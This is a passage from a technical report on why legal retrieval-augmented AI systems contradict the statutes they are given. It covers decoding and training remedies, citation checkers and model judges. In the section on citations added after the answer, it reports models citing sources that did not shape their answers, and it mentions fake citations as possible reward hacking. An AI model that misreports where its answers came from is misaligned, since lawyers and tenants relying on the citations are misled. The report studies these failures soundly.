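The distance between the information and the question did not fully explain the loss. With 30,000 blank spaces placed first and the information right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%. Shortening the prompt recovered much of the loss. With 26,250 tokens of essays, Mistral solved 35.5% of the word problems, compared with 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant information and then answered from the copy alone.

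So length alone can worsen small models' answers, but the evidence for larger models is mixed. GPT-4o lost little, and Gemini improved on one task. A Claude model lost 41.7 points on multiple choice at 7,500 tokens, but two of the four rows for Claude are identical in every figure, so that part of the table may contain a copying error. All these models are now old, and none of the tasks involved law. GPT-4o's results suggest that a few thousand extra tokens would be a minor problem for a current model compared with a misleading passage among them. The newer GPT-5.1 lost 35 to 55 points when its sources disagreed, in prompts averaging only a few hundred tokens.

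### Can similarity search represent the law?

The strongest argument for blaming the retriever is that similarity scores don't show which norm was in force on a given date, where it sits in the legal hierarchy, or which official act gave it effect. De Martim argues that a legal retrieval system needs all of this information.

In another example from Brazil, the constitution's wording on the presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988, but the Supreme Court has changed its position on whether a sentence can begin after a conviction has been upheld on appeal. It allowed this in 1991, required a final judgment in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and returned to the 2009 rule in 2019. For a given question, any score that depends only on the question and the text of the provision is the same in all four periods, so a better embedding model cannot help. The same is true of the Missouri camping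 law, whose wording did not change when the court struck it down.

Similarity is also symmetrical, because cos(*a*, *b*) = cos(*b*, *a*), but legal dependence often isn't. Item VI(b) is meaningless without the opening words of Article 150, which make sense without it. Some search models score a question and a passage asymmetrically, but those scores don't identify which provision governs the other. On this view, RAG has reduced invented citations, but the problem has moved "from the generator to the retriever."

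*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), which describes a system built for public offices, similarly warns that a passage may closely match a question's wording but not be in force or not apply to the question. The system therefore excludes such passages from its conclusion.

This is a convincing argument that similarity alone cannot guarantee the right law, but it doesn't show that the retriever caused any particular wrong answer, and de Martim offers no measurements. In several of the commercial errors, the search had found a document that stated the governing law. Ask Practical Law AI described the abortion test from *Casey* as current and cited three articles, all of which discuss the reversal of that decision. One mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. In oracle tests, where researchers supply the right provisions directly, many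 errors remain.

Even if a database records the dates of every version of a law correctly, someone still has to choose which date to search for. Huang and colleagues give the example of a guarantee from 2016 that comes before a Chinese court in 2023, after the law has changed. A date filter can't decide which event determines the applicable law, or whether an exception applies the new law to old events. Even the rule "take the latest document before the date" can fail. The US tax authority, for instance, publishes some annual figures in the autumn for the following year, so in December the latest document contains next year's figures instead of the current ones. *Deterministic Legal Agents* proposes a design that uses fixed operations to fetch versions and parent clauses, but a language model still interprets the question and writes the answer.

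The evidence supports blaming different components in different cases. If the generator received only the paragraph of *Lopez* that describes the old rule, the retriever or the splitter was at fault. If it also received the paragraph that overrules *Arturo D.*, the answer truly contradicted its source, and better search would not have prevented the error.

Researchers with access to the prompt could tell these causes apart by asking the same question three times. The first prompt would include only the description of the old rule, the second would add the overruling paragraph, and the third would also label the old rule as overruled. If the error disappears with the second prompt, the cause was probably missing text. If it disappears only with the third, the generator probably had the governing law but didn't treat it as authoritative. If the error remains even with the label, memory or misreading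 is the more likely cause.

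## Can a model be made to follow the supplied statute, and should it always?

Developers can make a model more likely to follow the supplied text by rewording the prompt, changing how the software picks each word, or training the model on examples in which the text and the model's memory disagree. These remedies mainly stop memory from overriding the text. They do less to prevent the model from misreading the text or taking a rule from the wrong passage, and they can do harm when the supplied law has been repealed or struck down, or is incomplete.

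### Instructions, quotations and repetition

An instruction to answer only from the supplied text takes almost no effort to add, and in Jeripity Venkata's experiments it made models copy a name from a one-sentence document nearly every time. Making such an instruction stricter helps less. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, began with a prompt that already told models to use the passage, then added that they should follow it even if it contradicted their knowledge. Across six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the average score rose from 56.9 to 60.3 on questions whose passage contained a swapped name, and from 63.6 to 64.8 on multiple-choice questions whose passage supported a false answer.

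In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues found that changing the strength of the instructions did not remove the effect of a conflict, but repeating the passage helped. Repeating the bare passage worked at least as well as adding an explanation of why the model's belief was wrong, when the two texts were about the same length. When the model still made errors, it tended to give the answer that appeared most often in the prompt. This is a risk in law, because three commentaries that restate an old signature requirement could outweigh a single copy of the current section 574b.

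Developers can also tell the model to quote the provision before it concludes, which works somewhat like repetition. Copying out the relevant information first helped the Mistral model that Du and colleagues tested, though the difficulty there was a long prompt, not a conflict with memory. Copying is the task that such conflicts disrupt least, so the quotation will usually be accurate. The model still has to draw the right conclusion from it, but a reader can at least see when the conclusion doesn't match the quotation.

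For M's objection, a more useful prompt would ask the model to quote the form requirement, name its section and state which declaration that section covers. A model about to apply section 568 would then have to write "notice of termination" next to the signature rule. This might prevent some errors in which the model applies the wrong passage, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

### Context-aware decoding

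Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, left the prompt alone and changed how the software picks each token. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the supplied text and once without it. It then combines the two logits for each candidate token:

score = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies each token's probability by a bonus that depends on how much the context raised it:

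adjusted P ∝ P(with context) × [P(with context) / P(without context)]^α

Suppose the answer to M has reached the words "the objection must be in", and treat each of two possible continuations as a single token. With α = 0.5 and invented logits:

| Continuation | With section 574b | Without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "text form" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| "signed writing" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 × 2.4 − 0.5 × 2.9 = 2.15 |

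Supplying the statute raised the logit of "text form" by 1.5 and lowered that of "signed writing", the old rule, by 0.5, but "signed writing" still had a slightly higher logit. The adjustment amplifies these changes enough to switch the answer to "text form", the statute's rule. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "text form" would rise from 40% to 65%. After the adjustment, the logit of "text form" exceeds that of "signed writing" by −0.4 + 2α, so any α above 0.2 switches the answer in this example.

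Shi and colleagues reported large gains on passages with swapped names. With α = 1, LLaMA-30B went from 9.6% to 37.7% correct. But LLaMA started from a very low score and had no training in following instructions. FLAN-T5 XXL, which had such training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on the unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

The rule itself causes that loss. When a model already knows the right answer, the passage barely raises the answer's probability, so the answer gets almost no bonus, while other words in the passage may get a large one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, with a passage that reads "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with ordinary decoding, but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. In law, most retrieved provisions presumably agree with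 what a good model remembers, and this side effect would occur in those cases.

### Adjusting the strength

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, reduce the side effect by choosing a new α for every token. They set it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context. If the context changes nothing, α is zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3 8B:

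| Decoding | Swapped names | Trivia | Maths with tables | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | 85.7 | 52.2 | 60.4 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 77.9 | 40.2 | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 82.5 | 53.0 | 62.5 |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage but loses about half of the gain on swapped names. The M example shows why. With only two candidate continuations, the divergence between probabilities of 40% and 8% for "text form" is about 0.11, or 0.07 with natural logarithms. Both are below the 0.2 needed to flip the answer, so AdaCAD would leave the old signature rule in place.

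Lee and colleagues' own method, factorized contrastive decoding, compares the full prompt with two altered prompts. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The other keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with one about something else. With *L* for a token's log-probability under each prompt, the score is

score = *L* + 1.0 × (*L* − *L* with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (*L* − *L* with the other passage)

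The researchers chose these weights after measuring what each replacement does. In the median model, replacing the passage moved the predictions 22 times as far as replacing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted memory, so they could amplify it strongly without disturbing ordinary answers much. The table shows the change in average score, in points, compared with ordinary sampling:

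| Method | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 |

The new method takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Like the others, it needs the model's probabilities at every step, so it can't be used with any generator whose vendor doesn't provide them. Lee and colleagues tested only short answers and multiple-choice questions, so the gains may not carry over to a legal memo of several paragraphs.

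In a side experiment, the researchers asked models to finish a well-known quotation with an unusual word. Contrasting this prompt with one that requested the familiar ending raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while contrasting it with one that had no instruction raised accuracy by 3.1. This suggests that a legal AI system could contrast a prompt containing the current section of a statute with one containing the superseded version. The two prompts would then differ only in the amended words, which the model needs to notice.

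### Training on conflicts

A developer can also use training to change how the model treats supplied text. In the simplest version, each training example pairs a question with a passage that contradicts the answer the model would give without it, and the model learns to give the passage's answer. Some methods add irrelevant passages so that the model doesn't learn to copy whatever it receives.

The newer methods try to teach a model when to follow the supplied text. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TCR, which trains two small encoders on facts from Wikidata along with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements. One encoder learns to recognise whether two texts concern the same subject, and the other whether they agree on the facts. A third signal estimates whether the model could answer without help. TCR converts the signals into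 extra input vectors placed before the prompt, and trains the generator to use them without retraining the whole model.

Ye and colleagues report that with TCR, misleading text displaced a correct answer 29.3 points less often than with prompting, and models used the supplied text to fill gaps in their knowledge 21.4 points more often. With 30% distractors in the context, accuracy with TCR fell by 7.2 points, compared with 18.4 for prompting and 16.7 for KAFT, an earlier method of training models to follow the context.

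TCR did not keep this advantage in an outside test. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on ClashEval. The score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. On unaltered documents, TCR scored 76.2 and a plain prompt 75.3, but on altered documents TCR scored −71.6 and the plain prompt −55.0. Pham and Tran were promoting a rival method, but the result still suggests that skills learned from one kind of conflict may not transfer to another. A legal publisher would probably need training examples built from real amendments.

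These examples would also have to make the model apply the new rule, because training on the wording alone hardly helped in the LeKUBE study.

### Misreadings and wrong passages

None of the decoding methods checks whether the model interprets the text correctly. If "text form" scores highest but the model misreads it as requiring a signature, a stronger preference for "text form" won't correct the misreading. Context-aware decoding can also disrupt reasoning that the model would otherwise have done correctly. In its fixed form, it halved Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions that required calculations from a table.

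Passages from the wrong section are an even clearer problem, because the method strengthens their influence too. Suppose the M prompt also contains section 568, which raises the with-context logit of "signed writing" from 2.4 to 3.3. Its adjusted score becomes 1.5 × 3.3 − 0.5 × 2.9 = 3.5, well above the 2.75 for "text form", so the method has strengthened the wrong rule. In Lee and colleagues' tests on questions with up to eight distractor paragraphs, context-aware decoding lowered the average score from 63.5 to 60.8, while their own method left it almost unchanged at 63.8.

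| Remedy | Memory overrides the text | Model misreads the provision | Model uses the wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the text | Helps, but less when the answer takes reasoning | Little effect expected | Little effect expected |
| Quoting before concluding | Probably helps | Makes the error easier to see | May help if the model must state what the section covers |
| Contrastive decoding | Helps | Can do harm | Can do harm |
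| Training on conflicts | Helps on similar conflicts | Could help if the examples require applying rules | Could help if the examples include distractors |

### When is the text more likely to be right?

Whether a model should follow the supplied statute depends partly on the question. If V's lawyer asks what a supplied section requires, the answer should describe that section, even if parliament has repealed it. If the lawyer asks whether M's objection is valid, the answer should state the governing law, for which the supplied text is only evidence. An answer to this second kind of question could repeat the Missouri camping law accurately and still be wrong, because a court struck it down.

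For a yes-or-no question, simple probability shows when the text deserves more trust than memory. Let π be the probability that an answer based on the text is right and *m* the probability that an answer from memory is right. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Assuming that their errors are independent, the chance that it is the text is

P(text right | disagreement) = π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*m*]

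The numerator is the chance that the text is right and memory is wrong. The denominator adds the chance that memory is right and the text is wrong. The text is more likely to be right than memory whenever π is greater than *m*.

| Situation | π | *m* | Chance that the text is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept database, recently amended rule | 0.95 | 0.40 | 97% |
| Well-kept database, familiar rule | 0.95 | 0.93 | 59% |
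| Unreliable collection, familiar rule | 0.50 | 0.90 | 10% |

The values of π are assumptions, but two of the values for memory are roughly realistic. GPT-5.1 answered 40% of Prior and colleagues' questions about new German law correctly without documents, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 93% on Cengiz's Polish exam questions, although those had three options. In the first row, the disagreement makes the text slightly more credible, because a memory that is wrong more often than right is evidence for the opposite answer.

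The case for following the text is weaker in the second row. When a good model disagrees with a good database about a familiar, unamended rule, the text is only a little more likely to be right than the model's memory. And π has to account for reading errors as well as bad text. If the database supplies the governing law 95% of the time and the model reads it correctly 85% of the time, π is only about 0.81, and memory is then more likely to be right.

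A single value of *m* for all law is therefore of little use, and a developer can do better by taking dates into account. If a provision changed after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned the new version, so *m* should be low. If the supplied version is older than the end of training, the model may know about a later amendment, so a disagreement between the model and the text is a good reason to check whether the text is still in force. Memory for exact wording also deserves less trust than memory for outcomes, since *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese law, found that most models struggle to reproduce provisions faithfully.

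The independence assumption fails when an outdated textbook is in both the training data and the search index. The retrieved text and the model's memory will then both contain the old rule, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

### What happens when a method always trusts the text

Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule for resolving conflicts can be right for every system. To test this, they asked the same general-knowledge questions with different sets of facts from Wikidata. In one condition the facts were right, and in another they pointed to a wrong answer. If a share *f* of the contexts is right, the expected score of any fixed method is a straight line:

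score = *f* × score on right contexts + (1 − *f*) × score on wrong contexts

The best possible method would adjust to the value of *f*, so its score is never below any of these lines. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B, again calculated as right answers minus wrong ones. The last column follows from the formula.

| Method | Right context | Wrong context | Beats a plain prompt if this share of contexts is right |
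|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.7 | −19.1 | |
| Context-aware decoding | 60.3 | −45.5 | more than 85% |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 | more than 79% |
| TCR | 56.7 | −41.5 | more than 96% |

AdaCAD had the highest score of any method when the context was correct. Based on these figures, it would score about 8 points higher than a plain prompt with a database that supplies the governing law 95% of the time. With a mixed collection of statutes, old commentary and web pages, it could easily do worse than the plain prompt.

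AdaCAD fails on wrong contexts because its divergence, α, measures how much the context and the model's memory disagree, not which of them is right. When the context was wrong, α averaged 0.375 if the model knew the right answer and 0.367 if it did not. In 267 cases, the model could answer correctly without context but was given wrong facts. With a plain prompt, it mostly declined to answer and was wrong 19.9% of the time. The error rate was 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD.

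These wrong contexts were cruder than most legal errors. The researchers replaced the correct answer with another entity, which was George Washington in 15% of cases. A repealed section looks like a valid one and was once correct, so a model may be worse at detecting it from memory than these results suggest.

Pham and Tran's alternative has the model write statements from memory. The method estimates how reliable each statement is, then weighs the statements against the context using a value of π that the operator sets. With π at 0.25, the true share of fully correct contexts, it scored 35.0 with Llama across all conditions, compared with 27.5 for a plain prompt. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scored 45.3, compared with 22.6 for the plain prompt.

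### The 60% error figure

Pham and Tran also tested their system on 1,000 questions from Housing Statute QA, the dataset on state housing law. They report that Qwen was wrong on 60% of the questions when it answered closed-book, without the statutes in front of it. This figure therefore does not measure how often the model misapplied the statutes.

| Qwen on housing law | Right | Wrong | No answer |
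|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 33.1% | 60.5% | 6.4% |
| Retrieved statutes, plain prompt | 29.0% | 17.6% | 53.4% |
| Text and memory combined, π = 0.25 | 20.0% | 18.0% | 62.0% |
| Text and memory combined, π = 0.99 | 28.3% | 19.5% | 52.2% |

With retrieved statutes, the model answered 17.6% of the questions incorrectly and left more than half unanswered. The search had found the right statute for only about 30% of the questions, so many of the refusals were probably sensible. The 17.6% includes answers written without the governing statute, so it doesn't measure how often the model contradicted a statute it was given.

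The 60.5% is also a doubtful measure of legal knowledge, because guessing on yes-or-no questions should give only about 50% wrong answers. Qwen may have leaned towards the wrong answer, or the format of its answers may have caused some of the errors. Pham and Tran's prompts for retrieved text asked for the name of a person or thing, and with the plain prompt Qwen began only 442 of its 1,000 answers with yes or no. Llama began none of its answers that way, and the researchers call its result uninformative.

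The comparison within the table is more informative. Adding the model's memory to the retrieved statutes made the results worse, and they recovered only as π approached 1. Pham and Tran therefore advise against using memory to correct statutes and recommend a π of at least 0.9, because the text is usually newer and more authoritative. In their general-knowledge tests, the Qwen system did 16.1 points worse than a plain prompt on questions about company owners, chief executives and other facts about organisations when the context was correct, because it sometimes relied on outdated memory instead. It could make the same mistake with amended statutes.

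### A rule without the case law around it

Trusting the supplied text is riskier when the text is correct but incomplete. Kannan's *Reasoning Over Recall* summarises a 2026 preprint that tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. The questions concerned hearsay, trademarks and a court's power over out-of-state defendants. The models answered first without documents, then with the relevant statute or rule but without the Supreme Court precedent that controls its use. Their combined accuracy fell from 87% to 78%.

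The drop was largest for hearsay, at 21 points. Kannan attributes this to the models following Federal Rule of Evidence 803, which lists exceptions to the ban on hearsay, but not applying *Crawford v. Washington*, in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can bar a statement from a criminal trial even if an exception allows it. Models told to reason as textualists, who keep strictly to the written words, lost up to 12.1%, while those told to consider real-world effects and wider principles lost as little as 3.8%. Telling a model to stick to the text may therefore increase the harm caused by incomplete text.

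The hearsay result may have a simpler explanation. LegalBench's published hearsay task asks whether a piece of evidence is hearsay at all. *Crawford* doesn't affect that question, and neither does Rule 803, which lists exceptions to the hearsay rule. The definition of hearsay is in Rule 801. If Kannan used the task unchanged, the models may have confused "falls under an exception" with "is not hearsay". In that case, Rule 803 was an irrelevant rule that misled them, rather than the correct rule supplied without its precedent. The study also never supplied the rule and the precedent together, so it can't show that doing so would have restored the lost accuracy.

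Both explanations lead to a similar practical conclusion. A related but insufficient provision can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have gotten right, and adjusting α cannot supply the missing law.

### Following the text without hiding the conflict

A legal AI system can base its answer on the supplied statute and tell the reader that the model learned a different rule in training. If the prompt contained the old section 574b, a good answer would tell M that this version requires a signature, that the rule may have changed in 2025, and that M should check which version was in force on 20 February.

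Pham and Tran's system writes answers of this kind, stating what the context says, what the model knows and whether they conflict. When the context contained wrong facts, Qwen gave a wrong answer without warning in 69.2% of cases with a plain prompt and in 11.1% with the new system. The system also flagged a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the context was right. The researchers didn't test whether people notice such warnings or act on them, and lawyers could learn to ignore them if too many are false alarms. The system raised the time per question from 0.07 to 5.2 seconds, which would hardly matter in legal research.

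The system also needs a rule for when to give no definite answer. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, answering has a better expected score than refusing only when the probability of being right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). Pham and Tran use *k* = 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. A tenant who could lose a home because of bad advice might set *k* at 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. The 97% for a recently amended rule in a well-kept database is above that threshold. The 59% for a familiar rule is below it, so the system should report the disagreement and leave the question open until someone has checked the official text.

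## Can checks and citations catch the contradictions that remain?

A legal AI tool can still contradict its sources after these remedies, so most vendors also give readers a way to check the answer, usually by linking each statement to a source. A working link shows that the source exists, but not that it supports the statement. For example, if a system tells M that the objection needed a signature and links to section 574b, the link leads to the right section even though that section doesn't require a signature.

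Free Law Project, a US non-profit that publishes court records, offers a free tool that looks up a case citation among more than 18 million. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that this catches invented cases. Checking whether a real case has been overturned takes a citator, a database of how later courts treated each decision, and checking whether the case supports the point takes "a careful read". *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives the example of a real court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quotes words that do not appear in the opinion.

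### Citations added after the answer

Some systems write the whole answer and then search for sources to attach. Others have the model write citations as it goes, but the model may still answer from memory and cite whichever passage looks closest. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model that remembers the old signature rule could cite section 574b only because that section is about tenants' objections.

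Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by having Command R+, a 2024 model built for RAG, answer general-knowledge questions with citations. They then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated those words, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random.

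Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a stricter version on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a citation only if it was attached to the sentence that the copied words came from. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Citations moved to the altered text in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models further trained to search for correct answers did no better, probably because the training rewarded answers and not citations.

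These results show that a citation can be poor evidence of where an answer came from, but none of the experiments measured contradictions or used legal text. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

### An incomplete database makes real law look false

The measured rate of false citations depends heavily on the database used to check them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statutes they cited in a database of provisions that Ukrainian courts had cited. With an early version of the database, which held about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared false. With a later version, which held 331 million, the rate for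 the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

Ovcharov explains the difference with a simple model. If courts have cited an article *k* times and the database holds a random share *p* of all citation records, then

P(article is in the database) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The early version held about 0.14% of the records in the later one. At that share, an article with 1,000 citations has a 76% chance of being in the database, while an article with 100 citations has only a 13% chance. This model's predictions were, on average, within two percentage points of the scores the early database produced.

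Ovcharov also checked 54 provisions that the early database had flagged, all from a fifth system's answers, against an official register of legislation and found that all were real. The later database flagged only four provisions. Two had article numbers higher than the last article of their code, one was a real article that no court in the database had cited, and one may have been repealed, though Ovcharov could not tell whether the model had invented it. Checks of academic references have a similar problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that an automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its sources.

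### Checking one claim at a time

A more useful check compares the content of an answer with the law. Suppose a system tells M: "Text form requires a legible declaration, but a tenant has to sign an objection by hand, and landlords seldom accept emails." The checker splits this into separate claims, pairs each with a passage and assigns a label:

| Claim | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Text form requires a legible declaration | Section 126b | Supported |
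| A tenant has to sign an objection by hand | Sections 574b and 126b | Contradicted |
| Landlords seldom accept emails | None | Neither |

Splitting text into claims is usually the easiest step. Das and colleagues report that about 98% of the claims their program extracted were valid, although their overall totals imply 87%. Neither figure accounts for claims the program missed. Splitting can also misstate the law by separating a duty from its condition.

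Pairing each claim with the right passage is harder because several passages may seem to answer the same question. Zhao and colleagues accepted support from any part of the retrieved text, so section 568 could count as support for the signature claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares each claim only with the passage quoted for it and lets any contradiction override partial support. If a legal checker flagged every claim that any passage contradicted, it would flag a correct statement of an exception because it contradicts the general rule. The checker therefore has to identify which passage governs, which is often what the generator got wrong.

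A checker given only the retrieved text also can't detect a conflict with law that the search missed. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should consider omitted authorities as well as retrieved ones.

### How accurate are the checkers?

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models as checkers. They had a language model write 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, some true and others altered in a specified way. Each checker received one claim and the full decision. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 81% correctly. On average, the checkers accepted as supported 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it neither confirmed nor refuted.

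| How the claim was altered | Correct label, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| The outcome reversed, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
| A name swapped for another in the decision | 91% |
| The majority's view credited to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| A plausible detail added | 81% |
| An argument added that the court never discussed | 80% |
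| A precedent added that the decision doesn't cite | 72% |

The checkers thus caught most one-word reversals but not all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled 9% of the reversed outcomes.

These results are far better than those of Das and colleagues, whose program found only 9 of the 31 contradictions their legal expert identified. Its labels matched the expert's for about 72% of claims about the GDPR and 75% of claims about the civil code. The program used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models probably explain part of the gap. Das and colleagues also set a harder test, because their program had to compare claims from real answers with several retrieved passages. Demir and Canbaz tested deliberately altered claims against a single decision, and took their labels from the instructions given to the model that wrote the claims, not from lawyers. Nobody has tested a current model against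 lawyers' labels on a large set of contradictions that arose naturally in answers about statutes.

Checkers also reject good claims. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 claims by Gemini that their judge model had marked as unsupported. They found that about 60% were fair summaries of several texts, but worded too differently from the originals. Lawyers are often paid to write this kind of summary, so they will find a checker that flags it especially annoying.

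### Why most flags can be false

Suppose that 5% of claims are contradicted, and that a checker catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 claims, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not contradicted | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are real, and 10 contradictions pass. In general, if *r* is the share of contradicted claims, *s* the share of these that the checker catches and *f* the share of other claims that it wrongly flags, then

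share of flags that are real = *rs* / [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The check is still useful. A claim without a flag has a 1.2% chance of being contradicted, compared with 5% before the check. But if flags on different claims are independent, 77% of answers with ten claims will have at least one flag, and lawyers may soon start to ignore the flags.

Lowering *f* helps much more than raising *s*. If the checker caught every contradiction but still flagged 10% of the other claims, 34% of its flags would be real. If it still caught only 80% of contradictions but flagged 2% of the other claims, 68% of its flags would be real.

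Combining two studies gives a rougher but more realistic estimate. In Das and colleagues' sample, the expert labelled 3.7% of claims as contradicted, 27.2% as neither supported nor contradicted, and the rest as supported. Demir and Canbaz's checkers labelled as "refuted" 94.3% of contradicted claims, 5.4% of claims that were neither, and 2.0% of supported claims. A checker with those rates would flag about 63 of every 1,000 claims as contradicted, and 35 of those flags would be correct. Even a checker that does very well on a benchmark might therefore be wrong in nearly half of its warnings.

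### Do model judges notice a replaced document?

A claim can accurately reflect a source that is out of date. The November 2026 study *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested whether model judges detect this, using 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. The study gave the judges an answer citing the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards. In some runs, it also gave them a line from a record of which standards were still in force.

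With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or all 48 of the outdated citations, but a simple lookup in the record would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Incomplete record added | Incomplete record with a warning |
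|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the evidence of the replacement throughout, but they mostly followed the record. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" helped little. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 again flagged 8 of 48 older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and Gemini flagged 6.

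A legal publisher could easily create the same problem by labelling every section in its database as current. If the old section 574b were still there with that label, a model judge might accept the signature rule even with the amending act in its prompt. Statutes may be harder for a model judge to check than internet standards, because most amendments change a few words and leave the rest in force. The study tested only the replacement of whole documents.

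### When the checker has learned the same mistake

The 80% in the example is an average, so a checker may do much worse on the contradictions that matter most. If the generator learned the old signature rule in training, a checker trained on similar text probably learned it too. The checker may then read "text form" in section 574b as requiring a signature and accept the generator's mistake.

Demir and Canbaz found that checkers sometimes rely on outside knowledge. One claim said a case was about leaving the scene of an accident that caused injury. The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, but most of the models used outside knowledge of what that law covers and accepted the claim. The claim was true, so this example doesn't show a shared error, and some lawyers would say the checkers were right. But relying on outside knowledge would also let a checker accept an outdated rule.

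Adding a second checker helps less if a shared belief makes both checkers miss the same contradictions. In the example above, the first checker misses 10 contradictions. An independent checker with the same accuracy would miss 2 of those 10. If 5 of the 10 came from a shared belief, the second checker would miss all 5 and probably one of the others, leaving 6 undetected. The second checker would also add about 86 false flags.

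The models in Demir and Canbaz's study did not make their errors independently. All seven mislabelled the same 8 of 3,396 claims, and if their errors were independent, we would not expect even one such claim. Some of those claims may have been hard or had the wrong reference label. Demir and Canbaz suggest letting several models vote, since most errors were not shared by all seven. A majority vote would be right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than the best model alone, because at least four models were wrong on 4.7% of the claims. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Zhao and colleagues found that two other models' verdicts correlated with their main judge's at 0.68 and 0.73, which could partly reflect shared mistakes.

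### Rules written as programs

A program does not share the generator's beliefs about the law, provided that a lawyer has written its rules correctly. For M's case, the rule could be:

required form of a tenant's objection = written form before 1 January 2025, text form from that date

A language model would extract the type of declaration, its date and the answer's conclusion, and the program would compare that conclusion with the rule. The program would reject the signature requirement for February 2025 every time, no matter how often the old rule appeared in the model's training data.

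The best evidence for this approach comes from Kordjamshidi and colleagues' tax cases. GPT-4o did far better on them when it only extracted the facts and a program applied human-written rules to those facts. When models also had to translate the law, as in Dou and colleagues' tests, they often chose the wrong rule. These experiments used programs to work out answers, not to check answers a RAG system had already written, so they don't measure how many contradictions such a check would catch.

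Researchers have also developed formal ways, such as the LegalRuleML format, to record when a rule is in force and when it applies. Encoding rules this way would suit deadlines, thresholds and form requirements. It would be much less useful for deciding whether losing a home is a hardship for M, because the statute leaves that to a judgment about the facts. Somebody also has to update the program after every amendment, or it will keep enforcing the old rule.

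### What human review costs

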